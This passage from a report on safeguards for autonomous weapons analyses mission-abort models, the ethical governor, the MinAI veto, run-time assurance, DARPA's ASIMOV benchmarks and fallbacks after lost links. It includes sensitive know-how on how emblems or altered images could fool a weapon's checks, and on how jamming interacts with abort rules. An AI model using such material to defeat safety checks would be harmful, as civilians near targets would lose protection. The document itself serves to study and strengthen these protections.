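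An invented example shows the trade-off between completing the mission and saving the drone. A reconnaissance drone has survived one shock. If it continues, it has a 30 per cent chance of crashing, and the mission succeeds unless it crashes. If it turns back, it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and the mission fails. If the mission is worth 1 and the drone is worth c, the expected loss is 0.3 × (1 + c) from continuing and 1 + 0.1c from turning back. These are equal when c is 3.5, so the drone should turn back only if it is worth more than 3.5 times as much as the mission.

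Levitin and Finkelstein find the same pattern in a more complex case, in which hackers attack two computers working on the same 100-hour task. If the loss from corrupted data is at most 10 per cent of the loss from a failed task, the best policy is never to abort. At 20 to 30 per cent, a computer should abort after the second attack, and at higher percentages after the first. Even at 90 per cent, it should abort after the first attack only if that attack comes in roughly the first 26 hours.

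These policies would be dangerous for a weapon that might hit civilians. A loitering munition destroys itself when it succeeds, so its loss is no reason to abort. In the drone example, c would be zero and the munition would never turn back. Sun and colleagues also prove that, in their model, aborting is never worthwhile after a certain point in the mission. But a munition should still break off, if it can, when a family arrives beside the radar in the last few seconds.

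Levitin and Finkelstein's models omit this case because they include the cost of losing a vehicle and the cost of a failed mission, but not the harm that a successful mission might do to other people. The models also assume that a vehicle cannot resume its mission after an abort, whereas a munition can often circle and try again.

Some of the research is still useful for weapons. Levitin and Finkelstein advise against starting a mission whose expected losses exceed the cost of withdrawing, and a commander could make a similar comparison before launch. Recent models also allow for faulty detectors. *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2025) covers both missed shocks and false alarms. In *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors* (Levitin and Xing, 2026), several detectors vote on whether a shock has occurred.

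A munition could use voting to detect people. Suppose it has three independent detectors, each with a 95 per cent chance of noticing someone and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the munition aborts when at least two detect someone, the chance of noticing a person rises to 99.3 per cent and the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.03 per cent. Unlike a persistence rule, voting causes no delay if the detectors work simultaneously. It adds weight and cost, and it helps much less if fog obscures the view of all three at once.

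Levitin and Finkelstein also consider two delivery drones that share one technician, who can guide only one of them home at a time. If both need to abort, the second continues its delivery until the technician is free. Several munitions might share an operator in the same way, but one waiting for an answer about people near its target should circle instead of continuing its attack.

A designer could adapt these models by adding a penalty for a wrongful attack. For a munition that nobody expects to recover, the value of the vehicle would drop out of the model. If the risk of a crash were also small, the designer would only have to weigh C_w against C_a, as in the threshold rule.

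## Building the abort check into the machine

Most published designs apply the commander's thresholds in a separate check between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that performs it. In the example, the munition's guidance software would propose a dive at the radar. The check would either pass the proposal on to the fins and fuse or replace it with a fallback action.

A check that is separate from the guidance software can be short enough for engineers to examine line by line, even if the guidance software is far too long for that, and the manufacturer can update the guidance without rewriting the check. A separate check can also stop some of the guidance software's mistakes from becoming wrongful attacks. In an invented example, the guidance software proposes a wrongful attack once in 100 missions and an independent check misses one wrongful attack in 20, so one mission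 in 2,000 ends in a wrongful attack. The improvement depends on the two programs failing independently. If both use the same camera and smoke hides a family from it, the check adds very little.

The check must also be able to stop the weapon in time. An aircraft can keep its missiles on the rack, so its check only has to withhold permission to fire. A munition that is already diving will hit something if its software does nothing, so its check has to make it turn away.

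### The ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind is the ethical governor. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan built a prototype at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding and described it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, and checks every lethal action the software proposes.

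The governor first turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission permits attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds these statements each time the robot proposes to fire. The design also relies on the robot's sensors to give every possible target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty score. Staff set a threshold for each class before the mission. The robot may not attack a target that scores below the threshold, but it can manoeuvre for a better look.

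Each rule is stored as a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a legal origin, a human-readable description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. For example, one formula forbids an attack if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement for a particular mission are stored in short-term memory.

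The governor checks prohibitions before obligations. If any active prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none applies, it checks for obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and the robot may fire only if at least one applies. The governor therefore also blocks attacks that are permitted but not obligatory. The obligation has to come from the commander's orders, because IHL never requires anyone to attack.

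If an attack passes both checks, the software searches for the least harmful way to carry it out. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries each release position from which that weapon would succeed. It discards positions that break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is still too high, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

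The threshold for "too high" depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 justified no collateral damage, 2 allowed a low level, 3 and 4 allowed a medium level, and 5 allowed a high level. Arkin and colleagues stress that these values are hypothetical. But with any values, whoever assigns the rating settles much of the proportionality question before the robot finds a target.

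When the governor blocks an attack, a gateway in front of the weapons replaces the lethal action with a harmless one. In the prototype, the robot resumed its mission. The governor also reports to the planning software and the operator which rule caused the block. The operator can override the block through a separate component called the responsibility advisor.

### One attack, step by step

In one of the team's simulations, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north and a parked taxi is to the south. The convoy has a necessity rating of 2. The control software proposes attacking every enemy it identifies, which gives the governor proposals to test.

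| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Has the drone identified the convoy with enough certainty? | Yes |
| Prohibitions | Does an active prohibition forbid attacking this target? | No |
| Obligations | Do the orders require an attack? | Yes, they require the drone to engage enemy convoys |
| Proportionality | Can the drone destroy the convoy with little enough harm? | Yes, from a release position that spares the hospital and the apartment building |
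| Permission | May the drone fire? | Yes, although anyone in the taxi may die |

During the search, the software rejected a release position from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It found no position that removed the danger to the taxi, and accepted that danger because the rating allowed a low level of harm.

The published algorithm searches through weapons and release positions but not through time, so it doesn't consider waiting for the taxi to leave or the convoy to move on, as a human crew might have. That would be a serious omission for the munition in the example, which has only one warhead. If the radar crew parks beside an apartment building, the munition's best way to reduce the harm is to circle for a while in case they drive off.

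The team's other detailed simulation had a clearer outcome. The drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a kill zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported why. The wording of the rules also affected both cases. The rule on cultural property covered targets near a landmark, but the convoy passed the first round of prohibitions despite being close to a hospital because the hospital rule forbade only attacks on the hospital itself.

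These simulations show that the logic works as its designers intended when its information is correct. Arkin and colleagues did not report how often the governor would fail with faulty sensor data, and they call it a "major assumption" that robots will eventually be able to tell targets apart accurately, with reliable measures of uncertainty. The prototype also seems to treat missing evidence as a reason to continue. If a new clinic were missing from the map, the evidence would not include it, and no prohibition would apply. Under the eight criteria written for the example munition, missing evidence is a reason to abort, which is safer but causes more false aborts.

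### Criticisms and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, attacks this assumption in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He calls the governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. By itself it cannot distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Sharkey adds that the Harpy drone can match a radar signal to a database but cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or the roof of a school. The example munition would have the same weakness if it had only a signal receiver and no camera.

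Some of this criticism is outdated. Sharkey thought that machines might gain limited visual discrimination, in narrow settings, within the next 50 years, but the software on newer Switchblade munitions already provides some. Sharkey was also wrong to write that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype included a logic interpreter. But an interpreter only combines the statements it receives. If the evidence wrongly describes a school as a barracks, the governor lacks the common-sense knowledge to detect the error.

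Arkin mostly agrees about the sensors. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* describes the work as "baby-steps" tested in simulation and far from ready for the field. Arkin says the profound problems still to solve include telling targets apart and recognising people who are out of the fight, and for that reason supports a moratorium on deploying such weapons, though not an immediate ban.

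Sharkey's objection about proportionality is harder to answer with better sensors. Sharkey separates the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. Software may select a bomb that kills 50 children at a school instead of 200, but that doesn't show the attack was worth 50 children's lives. The governor's search solves the easy problem. For the hard one, it relies on a table of necessity ratings that people have to fill in beforehand. This is acceptable if a commander knows the target and its surroundings, but much less so if the robot may find a target that nobody considered when setting the ratings.

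Arkin's main reply to critics is that robots should be compared with soldiers, who are frightened, angry and tired, and who sometimes commit atrocities. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is uncertain. Arkin (2015) would limit such weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and to wars between states, where they would encounter fewer civilians. They would work alongside soldiers and have human overrides. Arkin also suggests that a machine's most useful decision may be when not to fire, as with a cruise missile that could respond to conditions at the target.

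The comparison between a soldier without a governor and an autonomous weapon with one leaves out a third option. A force could put the governor on a weapon with a human operator, so that either could stop an attack and neither could start one alone. If the governor works well enough to justify an autonomous weapon, it should also make a supervised weapon safer.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the name "governor" is misleading, because a robot's designer or operator has a conflict of interest that Watt's steam-engine governor never involved. A mill owner wants the governor to work, because the owner loses the engine if it runs too fast. An army wants its targets destroyed, and most of the harm from a permissive governor falls on other people. The two-key rule protects only the legal prohibitions, and the same force still sets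 the certainty thresholds, the necessity ratings and the mission's rules of engagement.

Matthias also objects that morality is more than correcting deviations from a reference action, and that this view leaves out conscience and dissent. The objection works better against calling a robot ethical than against using the governor as safety equipment, because the governor can block an attack on a cemetery without a conscience.

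Sharkey also objects to the word "guilt" in a related part of Arkin's work, where it names a variable that rises with each ethical violation the robot perceives. When the variable reaches a limit, the robot may no longer use lethal force. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more accurate name. Under that name, it would be a sensible abort criterion, because a weapon that has made several errors on a mission should probably stop, whatever it is about to attack next. The word "guilt" suggests that the machine understands what it did wrong, which could lead a commander to trust it too much.

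### A weapon that only looks for reasons to stop

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Australian defence researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz proposed a much simpler check. They call it "MinAI", for minimally-just AI, and contrast it with Arkin's "maximally-just" design. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon carries a short list of fixed constraints. If it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected place or a sign of surrender where it is about to strike, it breaks off and follows a failsafe instruction.

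MinAI does not weigh obligations or run a proportionality search. It can veto a strike but never approve one, so its errors are easier to bound than the governor's. If it misses a red cross on a roof, the result is no worse than with an ordinary missile, provided that the safeguard has not made the planners less careful. Galliott and Scholz argue that complex moral software is more likely to introduce fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. They wanted forces to fit simple checks to the weapons they already had instead of waiting for more capable AI.

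A weapon can check its target against a map of protected places without image recognition. On 3 October 2015, a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said that November that the crew had sent the target's coordinates to headquarters before firing. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. Software can compare two sets of coordinates in a fraction of a second, and a weapon that did so could have held fire.

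Recognising a painted emblem is less certain. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Only small painted emblems distinguish them, and a sensor that works outside visible light may not detect the paint.

Some munitions already carry an onboard check of a target's type, but this cannot replace a check for protected status. According to Hinck and colleagues, the SMArt 155 artillery shell checks a vehicle's shape, material and temperature, and attacks only if at least two of the three match. An armoured ambulance could match on all three because it has the same hull and engine as the fighting version.

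MinAI would also do little for most civilians. A family sheltering beside the radar displays no red cross and has no reason to signal surrender, so the munition in the example would still need the separate criterion for people. The proposal is best understood as a minimum that any suitable weapon could meet, roughly as Galliott and Scholz present it.

### If the enemy misuses the signs

An obvious objection is that the radar crew could paint a red cross on their truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I. But perfidy means feigning protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy, so a crew that only wanted to save its radar might not commit it. The crew would still violate Article 38, which forbids any improper use of the emblem.

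The law will not stop everyone from misusing protective emblems, so Galliott and Scholz add practical safeguards. Their weapon aborts only in response to unexpected signs. If planners have already established that an emblem is false, they account for it when they approve the target, and the weapon does not abort because of it. The force can also ask the Red Cross whether a marked site is genuine, and the weapon logs each abort for later review. A false emblem might therefore save the radar once, but it would draw attention to the radar afterwards.

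Human crews already face the same trick, and a munition with a working link can pause and request confirmation, as they do. But a deception that works on one munition will probably work on every other munition with the same software. Researchers have altered road signs so that image software misread them, although another team found that a more complete detection system recognised the same signs correctly. Galliott and Scholz want to publish the code and training images for protected signs so that outsiders can find such weaknesses and help fix them.

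Hinck and colleagues propose going beyond painted emblems. A hospital could broadcast a signal with a secure code, and an approaching weapon would check the code and location against a database before breaking off its attack. They admit that a false digital emblem could halt an attack with no human involved, and that even a pause for human confirmation would give the defenders time to shoot the weapon down.

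They propose a digital certificate like those web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. A trusted body, which they suggest should be the International Committee of the Red Cross, would sign each emblem's certificate. It could then revoke the certificate of a misused emblem, or the certificates of all emblems belonging to a side that cheats. A munition that has lost its link could still verify a signature, since it can do the calculation on board, but it could not check whether a certificate had been revoked after launch.

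The plan's weakness is that it depends on many parties taking part. Hospitals would need transmitters, governments would need to agree on a standard, and manufacturers would have to refit or retire older weapons. For mobile forces, Hinck and colleagues consider putting radio tags on every portable weapon, so that anyone without a tag would count as protected. Few armies are likely to do this, because the tags would reveal where their weapons are.

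For the commander, misused emblems are a problem mainly because they cause false aborts. A weapon that ignored emblems to prevent these aborts would endanger real ambulances.

### Run-time assurance

The governor and MinAI are checks on targeting. Aerospace engineers have developed a broader method, called run-time assurance, for using complex software they cannot fully verify. Lui Sha, an American computer scientist, described the principle in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity.

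A typical system has a complex controller, which normally runs the vehicle, and a simple backup whose behaviour engineers can prove or test thoroughly. A monitor watches the vehicle and predicts what would happen if the backup took over. As long as the backup could still keep the vehicle safe, the complex controller stays in charge. The switch must happen before that stops being true:

Take over when time left ≤ time the backup needs + safety margin

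The munition's backup manoeuvre is a turn away from the target, which must begin at least 3 seconds before impact. If the monitor runs ten times a second and engineers want one check in reserve, the monitor has to act 3.1 seconds before impact, when the munition is 155 metres from the radar. Engineers could program the monitor to turn the munition away at that point unless every criterion shows a clear result. The munition would then abort if its camera froze, whereas it would carry on if the monitor acted only on an alarm.

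The best-documented military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's position and motion with a digital terrain map, and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 dived while the instructor shouted over the radio, and the system pulled it out. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

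The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions ranks last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. An F-16 flying at 300 metres per second in a 45-degree dive loses about 210 metres of height each second. If the system intervened two seconds too early, it would do so about 420 metres higher than necessary and could ruin an attack the pilot had under control. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot can also override it.

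A weapon's designers can learn from this rule against needless interventions, because operators who see too many false aborts will also look for ways around the safeguard. But they should change the order of priorities and rank preventing a wrongful strike above leaving the operator undisturbed. If the F-16 system acts too late, the person most likely to die is the pilot, whom the rule was meant to help, whereas a munition that breaks off too late harms people on the ground who gained nothing from having fewer interventions.

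The ground is also much easier to check than a target. It stays where the map shows it, and the laws of motion determine whether an aircraft can avoid it. The munition's limits on time and area are similarly easy to check, so engineers could verify a monitor for them to a high standard. A monitor for people or emblems has to rely on image recognition, the kind of complex software that run-time assurance was meant to keep in check, so it may send the wrong signal even if the switch works perfectly.

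Arkin's review for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, covers several related designs that researchers have tried on other machines. Brutzman's group tested constraints on an undersea vehicle that had to complete a search while staying out of forbidden areas. A British group used formal verification (mathematical proof about software) to check that an unmanned civil aircraft chose the most ethical plan available when it ran low on fuel or met an intruder. Researchers at Bristol put a separate ethical layer above the controllers of two small humanoid robots to predict the results of each action. Arkin concluded that use in battle was probably "a decade or two away".

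### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical judgement

Before a force can rely on any of these checks, it needs a way to judge how well they perform and how difficult their task is. In January 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, requested proposals for one in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). That December, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, including ones for Lockheed Martin, the software company CoVar and the University of New South Wales.

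ASIMOV aims to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. It builds no weapons or software for controlling them. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller describes a 24-month programme in two phases and compares the planned benchmarks to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s.

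The most detailed account of a scoring method is *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, a team that includes two Lockheed Martin researchers. The method starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and divides it into smaller claims until each is simple enough to test with evidence. It then scores the weapon on each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters record abilities beyond what the law requires, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm further.

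To produce the scores, the team first rates the difficulty of the situation and the weapon's capabilities, then runs the weapon through many simulated variations. Their example is the 2009 convoy, with the same hospital, apartment building and taxi. The simulator records what the weapon sensed separately from how it reasoned about the context and the engagement. This should help show whether a wrongful attack came from a bad camera or a bad rule, which the original demonstration did not test.

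The paper presents a method still under development and reports no scores for any weapon. It also leaves open how to combine results from different variations. If a weapon behaved lawfully in 980 of 1,000 simulations, a good average could hide the 20 illegal cases, which matter most. It is also unclear what a 10 per cent improvement on legality would mean, since an attack is either lawful or not. A rate of wrongful attacks, with a list of the situations that caused them, might be more useful to a commander than a single readiness level.

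CoVar is taking a more mathematical approach. Its technology chief, Pete Torrione, told Military Embedded Systems that the company's GEARS tool represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, which a simulator can use to generate tests. Torrione called this "a new mathematics of ethics". DARPA also funded *REBAR* (2026), the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness.

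Testing a weapon's reasoning separately from its sensing risks repeating the assumption that critics found in the governor. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), a study outside the published ASIMOV results, evaluates an autonomous weapon's decisions under simulated rules of engagement. It assumes that the weapon has trusted systems for recognising and tracking targets, and that these supply reliable scores for proportionality and for protecting friendly forces. A weapon could do very well on this test and still fail to detect the family beside the radar.

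## Choosing what the machine does after it breaks off

When a check stops an attack, the machine is still moving, often with explosives on board, so someone must decide in advance where it will go. If a munition turns away from a family beside the target radar but crashes into the next village, it may hurt other people instead.

The table compares six fallback actions. A force can combine them, for instance by having a munition hold for five minutes and then divert.

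| Action | Which machines can do it | What it needs | Whom it endangers | What it gives an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Aircraft and munitions, by circling; boats and ground vehicles, by stopping | Fuel or battery, and space clear of other traffic | Other traffic, and people below when the fuel runs out | Time to find, shoot down or capture the machine |
| Return | Aircraft, boats and ground vehicles; few munitions | Navigation, enough fuel and a clear route | Friendly troops at the base, if the machine is still armed | A clue to where the base is |
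| Land | Aircraft and some munitions | A suitable surface | People on or near the landing site | An intact machine, if the site is in enemy hands |
| Divert to a chosen point | Anything that can still steer | A point that planners have checked beforehand | Anyone who has moved there since | Little, if the point is remote or in friendly hands |
| Self-destruct | Mostly munitions | A working fuse and empty ground | Anyone within reach of the fragments | Debris |
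| Disarm | Anything that carries a warhead or weapons | A mechanism that makes the weapon safe | People near the crash, and anyone who later finds a warhead that did not disarm | Possibly a complete weapon |

The type of machine limits the choice. A ground vehicle can stop within metres and needs no fuel to stay there, so holding is the obvious default. But it may block a road that ambulances need, and an enemy patrol can walk up and take it. It could instead reverse along the route it came by, which was passable on the way in, though people may have moved onto it since. A boat can stop too, but it drifts. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it can circle for a while but must still come down somewhere. A munition in flight must also come down somewhere, and it has less fuel and carries a live warhead.

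Public accounts of fallbacks for armed ground vehicles are scarce. The US forces have published much more about large aircraft.

### A carrier landing that ended ashore

On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental US Navy jet, landed twice on the aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush*. On its third approach, four miles from the ship, one of its three navigation computers failed. According to Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013), the computers constantly checked one another. When the other two detected the fault, the aircraft pulled up by itself and waited for instructions from an operator on the ship. The test team then sent it to a NASA airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia, which was closer than its home base.

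The machine therefore aborted and entered a hold automatically, and people chose to divert it. *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) places the fault about two minutes before the planned landing. It quotes the Navy's programme manager saying that the team "decided that we had done enough for the day", which suggests that they diverted out of caution and might have been able to try again.

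The Navy had rehearsed breaking off a landing, which pilots call a wave-off. The programme's 16 precision approaches to the carrier included five planned wave-off tests, according to Naval Air Systems Command's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*. But the Navy had never operated the aircraft from a divert site.

The X-47B had a working link, enough fuel and a friendly runway within reach. Without the link, nobody could have told it to go to Wallops Island, so it would have needed a destination stored before the fault occurred.

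### When a large drone loses its link

A drone's link carries commands to the aircraft and sends back reports on its position and condition. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US civil aviation regulator, counts the link as lost if either the commands or the reports fail. Some aircraft then automatically switch their transponders to code 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers, and fly a route that the crew loaded beforehand. The Navy manual text *System Considerations* requires a means of automatic recovery in all cases, so that the aircraft's behaviour stays predictable. It adds that a drone without backup systems may need a separate termination system that a person can trigger.

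The U.S. Air Force calls this stored route the "emergency mission" on the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone. Its *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires crews to check the mission's status at least once an hour and pilots to keep updating the route so that it avoids bad weather, threats, high ground and restricted airspace.

On the way home from a distant area, crews delete each waypoint on the lost-link route as the aircraft passes it, until the remaining route lies within direct radio range of the base, typically 70 nautical miles (130 km). Otherwise an aircraft that lost its link near home might turn round and fly back to a point it had already passed. At low altitude, crews must keep the aircraft at least one nautical mile from high ground and allow for the turn it would make if the link failed. Like permission to attack, a lost-link route can go out of date.

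The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, has the most detailed public rules on where to come down. Under Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), planners look for a runway first. After an engine failure, the aircraft has about 45 minutes of battery power and can glide about 150 nautical miles, so planners try to keep every point on the route within that distance of an approved emergency airfield.

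If the aircraft cannot reach a suitable runway without undue risk to people and property, it should crash at a place that planners chose in advance, called a "termination point" on land or a "ditch point" at sea. Termination points must be in unpopulated areas, and ditch points must avoid shipping lanes and oil rigs. In the continental United States, Alaska, Hawaii and Guam, termination points must be on military land, and the command's director of operations approves them. The host nation approves termination points abroad. Units that approve a mission plan must consider loss of life first and damage to property second.

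The manual also covers what another country might learn from the aircraft. An election or a change in foreign policy can make an airfield unsuitable for protecting information, even if its runway is perfect. Staff review the list of airfields when they have doubts.

None of this guarantees that the aircraft will return. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes an MQ-1B Predator in Afghanistan that stopped sending data about 19 hours into a planned 22-hour mission. The crew followed the standard procedures but could not restore the link, and the aircraft never reached its base. According to the report, it presumably crashed, with no known injuries.

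A more recent loss is harder to interpret. On 9 April 2026 a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a maritime relative of the Global Hawk, was flying back to Sicily from the Persian Gulf. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) reports that it transmitted the lost-link code and descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes. It then reportedly switched to the general emergency code, and in the last phase it appeared to be heading towards Iran. But The War Zone's *Navy MQ-4C Triton’s Fate Unknown After Disappearing From Flight Tracking* (2026) treats the lost-link code as unconfirmed. The War Zone's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* (2026) reports that the Navy later classed the crash as a mishap without explaining it. The descent could have been a planned response or a fault, so the case is not good evidence about lost-link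 procedures.

### Boats that stop, and one that did not

Stopping can be dangerous even for a boat, which cannot fall out of the sky. In May 2025, when the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats, a number of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked through the night to tow them in, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that relays The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of boats that idled at more than a dozen.

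Anduril, which supplied the software, gives a milder account in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It says a software fault left several vessels needing a tow, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. Both accounts describe a malfunction, so the boats' "rejection" of their inputs was not a refusal as this report uses the term.

A stopped boat can also obstruct other vessels. In another Navy test off California, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were working on the software, a second one ran into its side and vaulted over the deck. Videos obtained by Reuters show the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Holding is safe only if everything else in the area can avoid the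 machine. This also applies to a munition circling among other aircraft.

Moving away can be worse than stopping. A Navy spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that an uncrewed boat under tow overturned its support boat in a Californian harbour on 23 June 2025. According to an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally released the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects, so it sped off while still tied to the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. He went into the water, and another crew rescued him. The drone boats were later fitted with a physical button to block such accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode.

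A rule to keep clear of other vessels is sensible in open water but dangerous on a tow rope, so it needs conditions on when it applies. A weapon's fallback needs them too. For example, a munition that destroys itself after losing its link must not do so while it is still in the launch tube.

### Bombs and loitering munitions

A bomb without an engine will land somewhere within minutes, so its fallback has to be a place to hit. The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, which tested bombs that share data and choose among targets, produced an unplanned example on 15 December 2020.

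The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* describes two modified Small Diameter Bombs released from an F-16. The bombs were supposed to find targets, rank them under preloaded rules of engagement and steer towards the most important. They detected a GPS jammer, ranked it below other targets and identified the two highest-priority targets. But the weapons had an improper software load, and the new target positions never reached the navigation system. Both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

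Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this as a default, because the software had ruled out the jammer and the navigation system had no directions to another target. Nobody had meant to test the fallback, so its success is more convincing than a rehearsed demonstration, though it involved only two bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* describes later flights in which pairs of bombs made synchronised attacks, some on one location and some on two.

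The Golden Horde bombs fell on the fail-safe location because they lacked new instructions, not because they met an abort criterion. The safety of the result therefore depended on the location. If planners had entered an enemy target as the default, the same fault would have caused an attack on it.

A loitering munition has an engine, which gives it more options. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300B20 Datasheet* (2025), for the small model, and *Switchblade 600 Datasheet*, for the larger one, both list wave-off as a "patented" feature. Both pair it with "recommit", meaning the operator can attack again afterwards.

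These are the manufacturer's claims, and AeroVironment's statement in ASDNews that operators can abort "at any time" cannot be literally true of the last seconds of a dive. An early AeroVironment datasheet gives the Switchblade's speed as 55 to 85 knots, which means it covers about 140 to 220 metres in 5 seconds. The same datasheet gives a flight time of 10 minutes, so if an operator waves off in the ninth minute, the aircraft has little time left to circle.

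AeroVironment also says it has delivered thousands of Switchblades and that "hundreds of combat engagements" have shaped the design, ASDNews reported in 2025. These figures support the claim that the weapon works in combat, but they don't include the number of successful wave-offs. A buyer would need to know how many times operators ordered a wave-off, how late they ordered it and where the munition went next.

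### Why jamming makes the choice harder

When an unarmed aircraft loses its link, its owner wants it to come down without hurting anyone or exposing secrets. An armed Reaper also carries weapons, but they can stay on their racks. Reaper crews must keep the master arm and trigger switches off until they intend to release a weapon. After landing, a ground team makes any remaining weapons safe before the aircraft taxis back.

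A loitering munition is itself the weapon, so its warhead goes wherever it goes after breaking off. If it flies back to the launcher, it endangers the crew there. If it comes down in a field and the warhead neither explodes nor disarms, a farmer may find it. States that accepted the treaty limits on scattered mines dealt with a similar danger by requiring a backup mechanism.

The enemy also influences how often the link fails. If a munition always breaks off when it loses contact, jamming may protect the target. If it always continues, jamming prevents the operator from calling off the attack, and only the onboard software can protect the family beside the radar. Neither rule is safe in every mission. A surveillance aircraft that turns back can usually fly again the next day, so its owner loses much less by being cautious.

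Some munitions already continue their attack after losing the link to the operator. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could lose the link and still pursue a target that the operator had already selected. The drones that Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact.

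Continuing an attack after the link fails is easiest to defend in cases like Spiderweb, where people had already chosen the targets and civilians rarely enter the military airfields being attacked. It is much harder to defend when the munition is still searching for a target, and the Pentagon's 2012 policy made roughly the same distinction.

The detection software on newer Switchblades also works when communications are degraded, according to a company statement in Seapower. In principle it could keep detecting people after the link fails, but this is useful only if the designer has made the weapon turn away when it detects someone.

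### Two fallbacks for the example

Suppose jamming cuts the link to the example munition in the fifth minute. The operator has chosen the radar and has just checked that nobody is near it. Should the munition carry on?

Using the invented figures from earlier, there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that civilians will settle beside the radar, and the onboard camera notices them nine times out of ten. After t minutes, the chance that somebody has arrived is:

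x = 1 − 0.99ᵗ

If the camera then reports nobody, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the remaining chance that somebody is there is:

0.1x / (1 − 0.9x)

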